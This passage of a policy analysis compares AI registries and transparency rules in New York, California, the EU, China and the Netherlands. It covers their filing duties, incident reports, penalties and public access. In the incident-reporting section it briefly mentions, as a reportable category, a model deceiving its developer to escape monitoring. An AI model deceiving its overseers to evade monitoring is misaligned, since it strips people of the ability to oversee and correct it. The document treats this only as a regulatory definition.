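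Developers publish information about individual models on their own websites. By the time it releases a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report covering the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks. A developer can remove trade secrets and security details from these documents but must say what kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years.

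New York goes further than the 2024 proposal by requiring large developers to send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office may therefore learn about a model that the public has never been able to use.

### Incident reports and penalties

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The theft of a model's parameters counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer that discovered the theft before anyone was hurt might not have to report it. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception happens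 outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

The office must review the reports that developers submit, so New York's information is more likely to be used than entries in a registry that only stores them. The office may share the reports with other government bodies, including the attorney general, but they are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. From 2028, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents.

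The public will be able to read the safety frameworks, the transparency reports and a list of registered companies. The law excludes contact details from that list but doesn't specify whether the office will publish the names of the companies' owners.

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) links the registration deadline to fines of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat offences. The law's section on registration sets a much smaller penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the running costs. The larger fines are for failing to publish or send required documents, making false statements, hiding incidents or failing to follow the company's own framework. A court might have to decide whether the registration statement counts as one of the required documents.

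At $1,000 a day, the fine for staying unregistered for a year would be $365,000, or about 0.07% of $500 million, the revenue above which a company counts as large. A fine of even 1% of turnover would cost a company with that revenue $5 million. The clause that sets the larger fines mentions only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer has to report incidents but faces no fine under that clause for hiding one. Individuals cannot sue under the act, and New York does not require customers to use registered models.

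### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 will take effect in 2027. Both rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports rather than a registry of models. New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. However, the two states set different deadlines for reporting most incidents, and California's is 15 days, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, while New York's go to its Department of Financial Services, which the law firm Jones Walker says has a reputation for strict enforcement of cybersecurity rules.

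The table compares the fields in the 2024 proposal with the requirements of the New York and California laws.

| Proposed field | New York and California |
|---|---|
| Developer's identity | Filed with the state in New York |
| Model's purpose | Published by the developer |
| Openness | Restrictions on use only |
| Parameters | Not required |
| Training compute | Not required |
| Amount and type of training data | Not required |
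| Architecture | Not required |
| Cluster speed and cloud provider | Not required |
| Security | Described in the published framework |
| Test results | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Monitoring after release | Plans for identifying and responding to incidents |

Most of the missing fields are numbers that an outsider could in principle check against chip records or invoices. The fields that remain are mostly the developer's own description of its practices. Unlike the proposal, the state laws allow a large developer to be fined for breaking its published framework. But the developer writes the framework, so it can reduce its risk of a fine by making vague promises.

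California has also begun to regulate the people who might check these descriptions. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws described in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for officially designating independent organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out audits needed to comply with state law. Like the proposed duty on customers, this rule requires no proof of harm, since an unregistered auditor breaks it by doing the audit.

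An auditor registry will help only if developers have to hire auditors. New York's law requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how much they were involved in assessing each new model. It does not expressly require an independent audit.

### Objections to the state laws

The software industry's main objection is duplication. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two auditing laws because it said they would create a separate system for one state while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws but also asked Congress for mandatory national rules. The objection is stronger against incident deadlines and audit rules, which differ between states, than against safety frameworks, because a developer can publish one framework for both New York and California. For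 this reason, Tech:NYC (2025), which represents technology companies in New York, welcomed the state's decision to follow California. New York can also accept incident reports made under a federal rule if that rule is at least as strict.

Federal policy could still affect the state laws. According to JD Supra, a presidential executive order does not by itself override them, and any challenge to them would need further action by agencies or courts.

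Another objection is that the records would attract spies and thieves. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that governments do lose sensitive data, and cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records. New York's registration statements would be a poor target because they contain no technical information. The summaries of risks from internal models are more sensitive, and the law requires the office to let only authorised staff see them. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. That might reduce duplication, but more people would have access to the reports.

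The objection about burden is weak for registration, since a large company can easily supply its address and a list of major owners. It is stronger for incident reports, because a company may have to investigate a serious accident and write to the state within the same three days. New York reduces this burden by asking for only a short initial statement, which the company can amend later.

### New York before the deadline

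Nobody can yet judge the results of New York's registry, because the law is not in force. The new office, DIGIT, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. The portal requires a login, and neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company that has registered, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

The state is still building its staff. The office made its first full-time hire in September, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). On 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A new state research centre at Binghamton University will have more than 80 researchers testing advanced AI systems and safety frameworks,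 according to Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State*. The centre could independently check developers' claims, although the RAISE Act does not require companies to give it access to unreleased models.

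## The EU database of high-risk AI and the duty to notify large models

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to its risks, creates two records that New York's law does not. The first is a database of "high-risk" AI systems, which has not opened yet but will be mostly public. The second is a set of notifications that developers of the largest general-purpose models must send to the European Commission, which must publish a list of those models. Developers have had to notify the Commission since August 2025, but the list does not seem to be public.

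### Who has to register

The database covers the high-risk uses in Annex III of the act, which fall into eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices can also be high-risk, but its makers do not register it in the database.

The European Commission's text of *Article 49* puts the duty to register on two parties. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must register itself and the system before putting it on the market. A public authority must register its use of the system before that use begins. Private companies that use high-risk systems have no such duty. Suppose a city and a bank use the same software to rank job applicants. An applicant rejected by the city could find the city's entry and follow it to the software, but the bank would have no entry, so an applicant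 it rejected would have to learn the product's name some other way.

National authorities keep separate lists of systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply. The finished EU database will cover neither these systems nor private users, so it will fall well short of the "comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU" promised on the Commission's test site, *High-Risk AI Systems Database*.

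### What an entry contains

The European Commission's text of *Annex VIII* lists the fields, which vary by the kind of system. Entries about policing and migration are shorter than the rest. The declaration of conformity in the table is the provider's signed statement that its system meets the act's requirements.

| Information from the provider | High-risk system | High-risk system for policing or migration | System its provider judges not high-risk |
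|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, trade name and intended purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether it is still on the market or in service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU countries where it is available | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data it uses and how it works | Yes | No | No |
| Declaration of conformity | Yes | No | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | No | No |
| Condition that justifies the exemption | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes |

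The database has no fields for error rates, bias test results or the number of people affected. The instructions for use may include accuracy figures, but a reader would have to search for them in a manual written for buyers. The database also has no field for training compute or for the name of any general-purpose model that a system is built on. Someone who learned of a fault in a model therefore couldn't search the database for the systems that depend on it.

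A public authority's entry gives its name and contact details and a link to the provider's entry. It also summarises the authority's assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights and, where the law requires one, its data protection assessment. These summaries may be the most useful part of the database, because only they describe how a particular office uses the system. But the authority writes them about itself, and it doesn't have to give a start date or the number of decisions the system has influenced.

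Providers and authorities register high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a restricted section of the database. Only the Commission and certain national supervisors can open it, so a journalist could not use the database to find out whether the local police use such a system. There are obvious reasons to keep some police methods secret, but they don't clearly justify shortening entries that only officials can read. An entry includes a police system's purpose but not the data it uses, and the police force doesn't have to file a summary of its rights assessment. Shorter entries may limit the damage from a leak, but they give supervisors less information about police software than the public gets about recruitment software.

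### When a provider exempts its own system

Under Article 6(3), a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it meets certain conditions and poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* gives the examples of a system that only performs a narrow procedural task and one that refines work a person has already done.

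The provider makes this judgement itself, without prior approval, though it must document its reasons before selling the system and show them to national authorities on request. A provider that claims the exemption avoids the act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, logging and human oversight, so it has a strong incentive to interpret the conditions generously. For example, software might check job applications for completeness and move the incomplete ones to the bottom of the pile. Its provider might call that a narrow procedural task, while a rejected applicant might argue that the software had decided which applications anyone would read.

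An outsider can dispute an exemption only if they know the provider has claimed it. The AI Act therefore requires providers to register exempted systems too. Without this requirement, an outsider couldn't tell whether a system missing from the database was exempt, illegally unregistered or outside Annex III altogether.

### The attempt to drop the duty

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the act. One amendment would have ended the registration requirement for systems that providers had exempted.

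In *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), the Commission argued to officials from the member states that the change would reduce the burden on companies without weakening protection, because the conditions for an exemption would stay the same and providers would still have to document their reasons. It was preparing guidelines on when the exemption applies. Companies would also no longer risk a penalty for failing to register an exempt system.

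Industry largely welcomed the proposal, but civil society groups and some legislators feared an enforcement loophole, according to *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The critics had the better argument, because a document in a company's files protects nobody unless an authority knows to ask for it, and the database is the obvious way to find out. The burden was also small, since a provider that has already written its assessment can quickly fill in a short form. The Commission's point about penalties has some merit for small companies that are unsure whether Annex III covers them, but clear guidelines would help them without hiding the exempted systems.

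Parliament and the member states restored the duty in a provisional deal in May 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*). Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), came into force on 27 July. Its preamble calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

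The final law nevertheless removed two fields that the original act had included in the entries for exempted systems, a short summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system was available. Someone challenging an exemption would most want to read the reasons. The entry will still name the condition the provider relies on, so a reader can compare it with the system's stated purpose. If a provider says its product ranks candidates but also claims that it performs only a narrow procedural task, a reader will see the contradiction. A vaguer description of the product would make the claim much harder to challenge.

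Exempted systems for policing and migration are the hardest to challenge. Their entries go into the database's restricted section and leave out even the condition that the exemption relies on, so a supervisor would have to ask the provider why it considers the system exempt.

### A duty that started before the database

The omnibus delayed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Those for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The main reason was that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date. IAPP's *European Commission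 delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause.

However, the omnibus did not change the start date of Article 49, which is in a different section of the act from the postponed rules. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, pointed out that companies might therefore have had to register by 2 August 2026, even though the Commission would not open the database until the second half of 2027.

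In practice, the duty probably means little before December 2027. Article 6, which defines a high-risk system and contains the exemption, is among the postponed rules. A provider also can't sensibly declare that its system meets requirements that do not apply yet. The legislators could have avoided the confusion by also postponing the article that imposes the duty.

The European Commission's test site shows what the database may look like. Its *High-risk AI systems* page lists 23 registered systems, including one named "AI_BIAS" from a company called "AI Bias Provider". Its *Deployments* page lists 22 uses, one of them by "HRAIS DEPLOYER1". These are almost certainly test entries. Until the real database opens, people who want to know which algorithms their government uses must rely on national lists, such as the Dutch Algorithm Register.

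Many systems will be missing from the database even after it opens, because the high-risk rules don't apply to a system that was on the market before the start date unless its design later changes significantly. A company could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and still be selling it, unregistered, in 2035. Few software products stay the same for eight years, but the company will be the first to judge whether a change is significant. The exemption also gives companies a reason to launch before the start date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change.

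### Notifying the Commission of large models

The act's second record covers models, which developers and their customers can build into many different systems. The act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models, and classifies it as posing "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of it becoming known that the model will pass it, whichever is earlier.

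The earlier trigger will usually set the deadline. The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total compute before they start a large training run. In the earlier example, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 29 days, but the developer would have known from its plans that this would happen. If it decided in late April to start the run on 1 May, its notification would be due by mid-May at the latest. Under the quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, it would first have reported the same run on 15 July.

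Developers have some room to delay notification, because the act regulates only models that reach the EU market. A developer that has not decided whether to offer a model in Europe may be able to argue that the duty has not begun. Using a model only inside the company counts as placing it on the market if the model is essential to a service for customers in the EU or affects the rights of people there. The act does not cover models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.

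A provider can contest the classification by sending arguments with its notification. It must show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, and it generally can't rely on safeguards, such as the model's refusal of dangerous requests. The extra duties for systemic-risk models, such as assessing and reducing those risks, apply while the Commission considers the arguments and end only if it accepts them.

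The Commission can also classify a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. This partly answers the objection that compute is a poor measure of danger, since the Commission can still bring a small but very capable model under the rules. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also adjust the threshold when changes in technology make that necessary.

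### What counts as one model

The Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model, whatever the provider calls it. This means companies don't have to notify the Commission of every minor update. But a provider could also greatly improve a model through later training and sell it under a new name without having to notify the Commission again. The 20% rule in *AI Model Registries* was meant to catch such improvements.

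Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the act. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, therefore gets the extra time. The Commission accepts that a version released now may also qualify if it derives from an old enough training run, and that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether it does.

A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for it only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the largest Llama 3 model, that threshold is nearly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use more than 10^25 FLOP to modify that model, enough to require notification if it were training a new one, and the Commission would normally not treat the company as the provider. The Commission says few modifications are currently that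 large.

### The public list and the confidential file

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No such list appears to be public. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. At that time, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) described new channels for complaints and whistleblowers and announced a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, but it did not mention a list of models.

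Even a bare list of model names would be useful, because outsiders can often estimate a model's training compute well enough to tell that it should be listed. If Epoch AI estimated a model's training compute at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the model would be above the EU threshold even if that estimate were three times too high. If the model was missing from the list, anyone could ask why. At present, nobody outside the Commission can tell whether a developer has failed to notify it or the Commission has not published the name.

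The provider must keep the detailed information in technical documentation. Under Annex XI of the act, this covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, training compute and energy use. For systemic-risk models, the provider must add its test methods and results. *AI Model Registries* proposed that developers file much of this information with a government, but in the EU they only have to hand it over when the AI Office asks. A national authority that needs the documents must ask the AI Office to request them. Companies that build products on a model receive a separate set of documents, and the public gets a summary of the training content.

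### Checks, readers and penalties

Neither record depends on an independent check of each entry. For most systems in the database, the main evidence of compliance is the provider's own declaration. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, must also supply a certificate from an outside assessor. But the restricted section omits the certificate, so entries for biometric systems used in policing and migration will not include it.

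A model's provider chooses how to calculate training compute, within the Commission's 30% margin of error. The AI Office can compare the result with the technical documentation, but both come from the provider. A whistleblower may be the best source of evidence that a provider has understated its compute or failed to notify the Commission.

The database should have more readers than the notifications, because journalists, unions and rejected applicants will be able to search most of it. The omnibus also clarified how equality bodies and other national authorities that protect fundamental rights can follow up an entry. They can obtain documents through the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the act and must request them from the company if necessary. An equality body that doubted an exemption could use this power to get the provider's reasons, which the public entry no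 longer summarises. This will work only if the national authorities have enough staff, and delays in setting them up were one reason for the omnibus.

The AI Office is the main reader of the model notifications. It has to consider a provider's arguments against classification. But unlike the US Commerce Department's proposed rule, Article 52 does not require it to question a provider that accepts the classification.

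The EU's penalties are much larger than New York's $1,000 a day for failing to register. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Member states must set penalties for other breaches of the act, including failure to register a system. The AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It can fine those companies and charge them daily until they obey its decisions, which it must publish with the companies' names.

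The notification also has an effect without any fine, because the developer of a model above the threshold immediately takes on extra safety duties. It is still unclear whether developers are carrying out those duties. The Commission has been able to fine them only since 2 August 2026, and without the list, outsiders don't know which models to ask about.

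## China's algorithm filing system

China has the longest-running compulsory AI registry that covers private companies. It dates from March 2022, more than five years before the EU's database is due to open, and is run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. A company has to file if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of how much compute the service uses. A consumer app that swaps faces in videos may therefore have to file, while a company that trains a very large model only for internal use does not.

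### The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms

The system's first rules, the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), cover algorithms that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, filter search results or dispatch workers such as couriers. Only services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" have to file, and the rules define neither phrase.

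A provider has 10 working days after launching a service to file its name, the form of the service, the field it will be used in, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report. It also submits proposed text for its public entry. The CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to publish the entry and issue a filing number, which the provider must display on its website or app with a link to the entry. Officials can refuse a filing only if the documents are incomplete, and they must explain why.

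A company must update its filing within 10 working days of changing a service and cancel the filing within 20 working days of closing the service. On paper, the system requires registration but not a license. McKernon and colleagues later recommended the same approach for frontier models, but under China's rules the company files after launch.

### A second process for generative AI

In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, images, sound and video) extended the duty to file. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), the duty now applies both to companies that offer such services and to those that supply the technology behind them. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and once for its business products.

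The Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC's) *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* came into force on 15 August 2023. They mostly repeat the earlier duties, requiring providers of public generative AI to carry out a security assessment and file under the 2022 rules. But the CAC also set up a second, much more demanding process that is barely apparent from the measures.

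The best account of this process is by a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, drew on official documents and on interviews with several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. A company usually starts with the ordinary algorithm filing, which the lawyers described as largely a formality. If it offers generative AI to the public, it then has to make a second filing with at least five attachments:

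- a security self-assessment
- the service agreement for users
- the rules its staff follow when labelling training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- a set of test questions

The company must also create accounts that let provincial officials test the model before its release. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced this testing. If the officials don't like the answers, the company retrains the model and the officials test it again, sometimes for several rounds. The lawyers contradicted one another on other points, including whether the company or the CAC starts the process, but agreed that the procedure kept changing.

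The process is lighter for an app that only calls a model another company has already filed. The app's developer registers it with the local cyberspace office.

### Weibo's entry and the confidential file

In August 2022 the CAC published its first thirty filings, which included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) found that a public entry was usually a single page with six short answers.

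One entry describes the "hot search" feature of Weibo, a large Chinese social network, which ranks the topics attracting most attention. The company's explanation amounts to a formula:

ranking score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate

The filing lists Weibo as responsible for the algorithm and shows that a topic rises when people search for it, discuss it and share it. But the formula doesn't specify how Weibo measures each kind of popularity or over what period. Sheehan and Du point out that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed most of what the filing discloses.

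The formula also leaves out human decisions, although the 2022 rules require providers to set up ways for staff to intervene, and to promote "mainstream value orientations" in places such as hot-search lists. Someone who suspected that Weibo had buried a topic could not use the formula to check.

Entries for generative models can be even shorter. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* lists one from Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company, with the filing number ZheJiang-CaiNiaoWuLiuDaMoXing-20240116. The number contains Cainiao's home province, the model's name ("Cainiao large logistics model") and a date in January 2024. A customer could use it to identify the company behind the model, but not the model's training data or test results.

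The CAC sees much more of each filing than the public does. Sheehan and Du worked out some of the hidden fields from screenshots in the registry's user manual, and Bit Wise's interviews identify the documents filed for generative AI.

| Information | Public | CAC |
|---|---|---|
| Company, product and filing number | Yes | Yes |
| Short description of the algorithm | Often | Yes |
| Name and source of each training dataset | No | Yes |
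| Use of biometric or other personal data | No | Yes |
| Security self-assessment | No | Yes |
| Blocked keywords and test questions | No | Yes, for public generative AI |

Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies also had to hand over their code, though some observers had assumed they did. None of the known fields covers training compute either.

Officials may not understand the filings they receive. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC at a meeting. The tests of generative models are a better check because officials can see how a chatbot answers a sensitive question, but they can't confirm that the company has listed its training data truthfully.

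### How many services have filed

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the full filing and another 955 applications had completed the lighter registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Companies added 497 full filings and 520 light registrations in those ten months, so light registrations are now growing faster.

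These figures exclude the much larger number of ordinary algorithm filings. The CAC publishes its deep synthesis filings in batches, and Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* dates the nineteenth batch to 30 October 2026. There doesn't seem to be an official running total, but Trivium China counted 3,234 deep synthesis records by April 2025. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 records up to November 2025, including those for generative AI services.

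The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026) announced a single website where companies file generative AI, deep synthesis, other algorithms and blockchain services. The site opened on 9 November 2026, and the public can search its entries, which may make them easier to count.

A filing can cover many versions of a model. Qian found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two quite different models, share one entry, and that few developers had refiled after an update. In its latest notice, the CAC likewise recorded a change to only one of more than a thousand filed generative services in September and October 2026, although AI companies often release new versions. The registry therefore covers public services fairly well but gives little information about the models they currently run on. It also omits military research, services offered only abroad and models that companies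 use internally.

Another reason the totals are a poor measure of technical progress is that many local governments pay companies to file. Qian found that dozens of cities offer one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. The largest reward is fifty times the maximum fine for not filing, which the 2022 rules set at 100,000 yuan. The rewards must help coverage, but they also encourage companies to file models of little importance.

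Local officials present the number of models filed as an achievement. The Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reports more than 200 filed models, or 30% of the national total.

### Registration or licence?

Researchers disagree about what the filing system is for. Carnegie Endowment (2023) described the registry as a repository of information on how companies train their algorithms. Sheehan and Du thought officials would at least learn from it what they didn't know and have a basis for demanding more information. They compared it with China's early internet controls, which looked clumsy until the government learned enough about the industry to tighten them.

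The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang also considers the requirement fairly light. She reports that many AI companies only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and don't need a licence before launch. Sheehan later concluded nearly the opposite, that officials had begun to treat registration as a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them.

Descriptions of the system as registration and as licensing can both be right, because they may refer to different routes. The ordinary algorithm filing is close to simple registration, and so, probably, is the local registration of apps built on filed models. But a company that wants to offer its own chatbot to the public can't launch it until officials have tested and accepted it, so in practice it needs a licence. The waiting times are consistent with this distinction. Qian found that review typically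 takes two to five months for newly developed models, compared with about six weeks in the 2022 rules.

The CAC publishes only successful filings, so there is no reliable measure of how often it blocks a model. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed the process. The rest had not necessarily been refused, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again. But an endless review would be much the same as a refusal for a start-up that is running out of money.

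This arrangement gives officials more discretion than an openly declared licence would. A licensing law would normally set out the grounds for refusal and a way to appeal, but the only ground the 2022 rules mention is incomplete documents. A national standard, available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, gives companies some guidance by setting basic safety requirements for generative AI services, but companies still don't know exactly what officials will ask.

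Everyone interviewed for Bit Wise expected the tests to focus on content. The 2023 measures require chatbots' output to reflect "core socialist values", and filings must include a list of banned keywords. Content control is therefore central to the generative AI process, but the rules have always had other aims too. The 2022 provisions also forbid charging customers unfairly different prices and protect workers whose shifts and pay depend on an algorithm.

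In principle, officials could use the same process to hold back a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but they would need different tests and more technical expertise. In 2024, one lawyer said the CAC was already struggling to keep up with filings and was considering full reviews only for high-risk models. That August, the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and cut companies' costs.

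### Penalties and removals

The formal penalties are small. The authorities first warn a provider that fails to file and order it to correct the failure. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to its service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,300). If a company obtained its filing with false documents, the CAC must cancel the filing and may impose the same fine.

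Documented cases of fines for failing to file, or of filings cancelled for false information, are hard to find. The CAC does act against AI services for other reasons. In April 2026 it took measures against the video editor CapCut and two other consumer services similar to ByteDance's for failing to label AI-generated content properly, according to gmt8press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026). The measures included summoning the companies for interviews, issuing warnings and ordering corrections.

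The CAC also enforces its rules through campaigns. In one, it ordered local offices to put the new algorithm rules into effect, according to DigiChina's translation of the order, *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action*. Southcn's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the CAC was in the second phase of another campaign, against abuses of AI applications. Such campaigns make it hard to tell whether officials found a company through its filing or in some other way.

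For most companies, including foreign ones, losing access to the Chinese market is a more serious threat than a fine of $14,300, especially if they have millions of devices to sell. In July 2026 the authorities announced that Apple Intelligence was among seven newly filed AI services for phones, according to Sina Tech's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). By November Apple had completed a filing to extend the service to its tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

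### Who can question the companies

The system makes companies answerable mainly to the state. For each filed service, the CAC knows which company provides it, holds a confidential file and can order changes. Providers must keep network records and give inspectors technical help. This makes the CAC a forum in Bovens's full sense, and few AI registries have such a forum.

The public gets much less information. People can search the entries and complain to the authorities, and under the 2022 rules a provider must give an explanation if its algorithm has a major effect on a user's rights. But the public can't read the self-assessments or learn why officials accepted a model. Sheehan and Du contrast this with model cards, short documents in which some developers report how well a model works for different groups of people, and which readers can use to look for bias. In China, the government decides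 what counts as a risk and whether a company has dealt with it.

One requirement does help users. An app that relies on a filed or registered generative AI service must show the model's name and number in a prominent place or on its product page. Someone who gets harmful advice from a health app can therefore find out which company's model produced it. The EU database has no field that links an app to the model it uses.

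So far, the most visible users of the public lists have been analysts studying China's AI industry. Trivium China used them to estimate that state-linked organisations had registered about 22% of the generative tools, and Qian found five medical assistants deployed by public hospitals. In those cases, one part of the state reviews another. A patient who doubts a hospital's assistant can find little more than its name on the lists.

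## The Dutch Algorithm Register

The Netherlands built its Algorithm Register to make the government accountable to citizens, whereas China's filing system makes companies accountable to the government. The register is a national website where public bodies describe the algorithms they use. Anyone can read it, and it held 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026. No law requires public bodies to publish there, so the register depends on their willingness to disclose their own algorithms, including any that might embarrass them.

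### From a benefits scandal to a national website

The register is a response to the childcare benefits scandal. Dutch officials used algorithms to flag people for possible fraud and wrongly accused thousands of them, according to *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (DutchNews.nl, 2024). The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. A court in The Hague had ruled in 2020 that SyRI, another system for detecting welfare fraud, violated human rights. The government had disclosed little about how SyRI worked, which *Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021) describes as crucial to the case.

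Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registries of AI. *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, which the philosopher Luciano Floridi wrote within weeks of the launch, dates it to 28 September 2020 and cites Helsinki's announcement from that day. An official article, Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026), gives the year as 2019, which is almost certainly wrong. Helsinki started with five entries and Amsterdam with three.

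Sources also give two dates for the national registry. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to parliament, puts its launch in early 2022. According to Compact's *Beyond transparency*, the government presented it in December 2022, with over a hundred algorithms from 12 organisations. The later date fits better with the Dutch data protection authority's count, which starts in early 2023. Amsterdam merged its own registry into the national one on 1 January 2025.

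### What an entry contains

The city registries had fields for what a system did, where and how the city used it, which data had trained it, how officials had checked it for bias, and what part people played in its use. Each entry also named the person and department responsible, and readers could send feedback.

In 2021 the homepage of Amsterdam's register listed three systems. One helped control parking by recognising objects, another sorted complaints about public spaces, and the third estimated how likely someone was to be illegally renting out their home to tourists. Cath and Jansen call these uses largely uncontentious, though the third singles out residents for suspicion.

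The parking entry was accurate but incomplete. It described the software the city used to check parked cars, but not the scanning vehicles that companies also drove around Amsterdam, because the registry covered only the municipality's own systems. Another entry described a monitor that checked whether people were keeping 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic, but it did not cover the police's facial recognition trials in the same places. In the summer of 2021, the city removed this entry from the homepage without a clear explanation, although the page itself stayed online.

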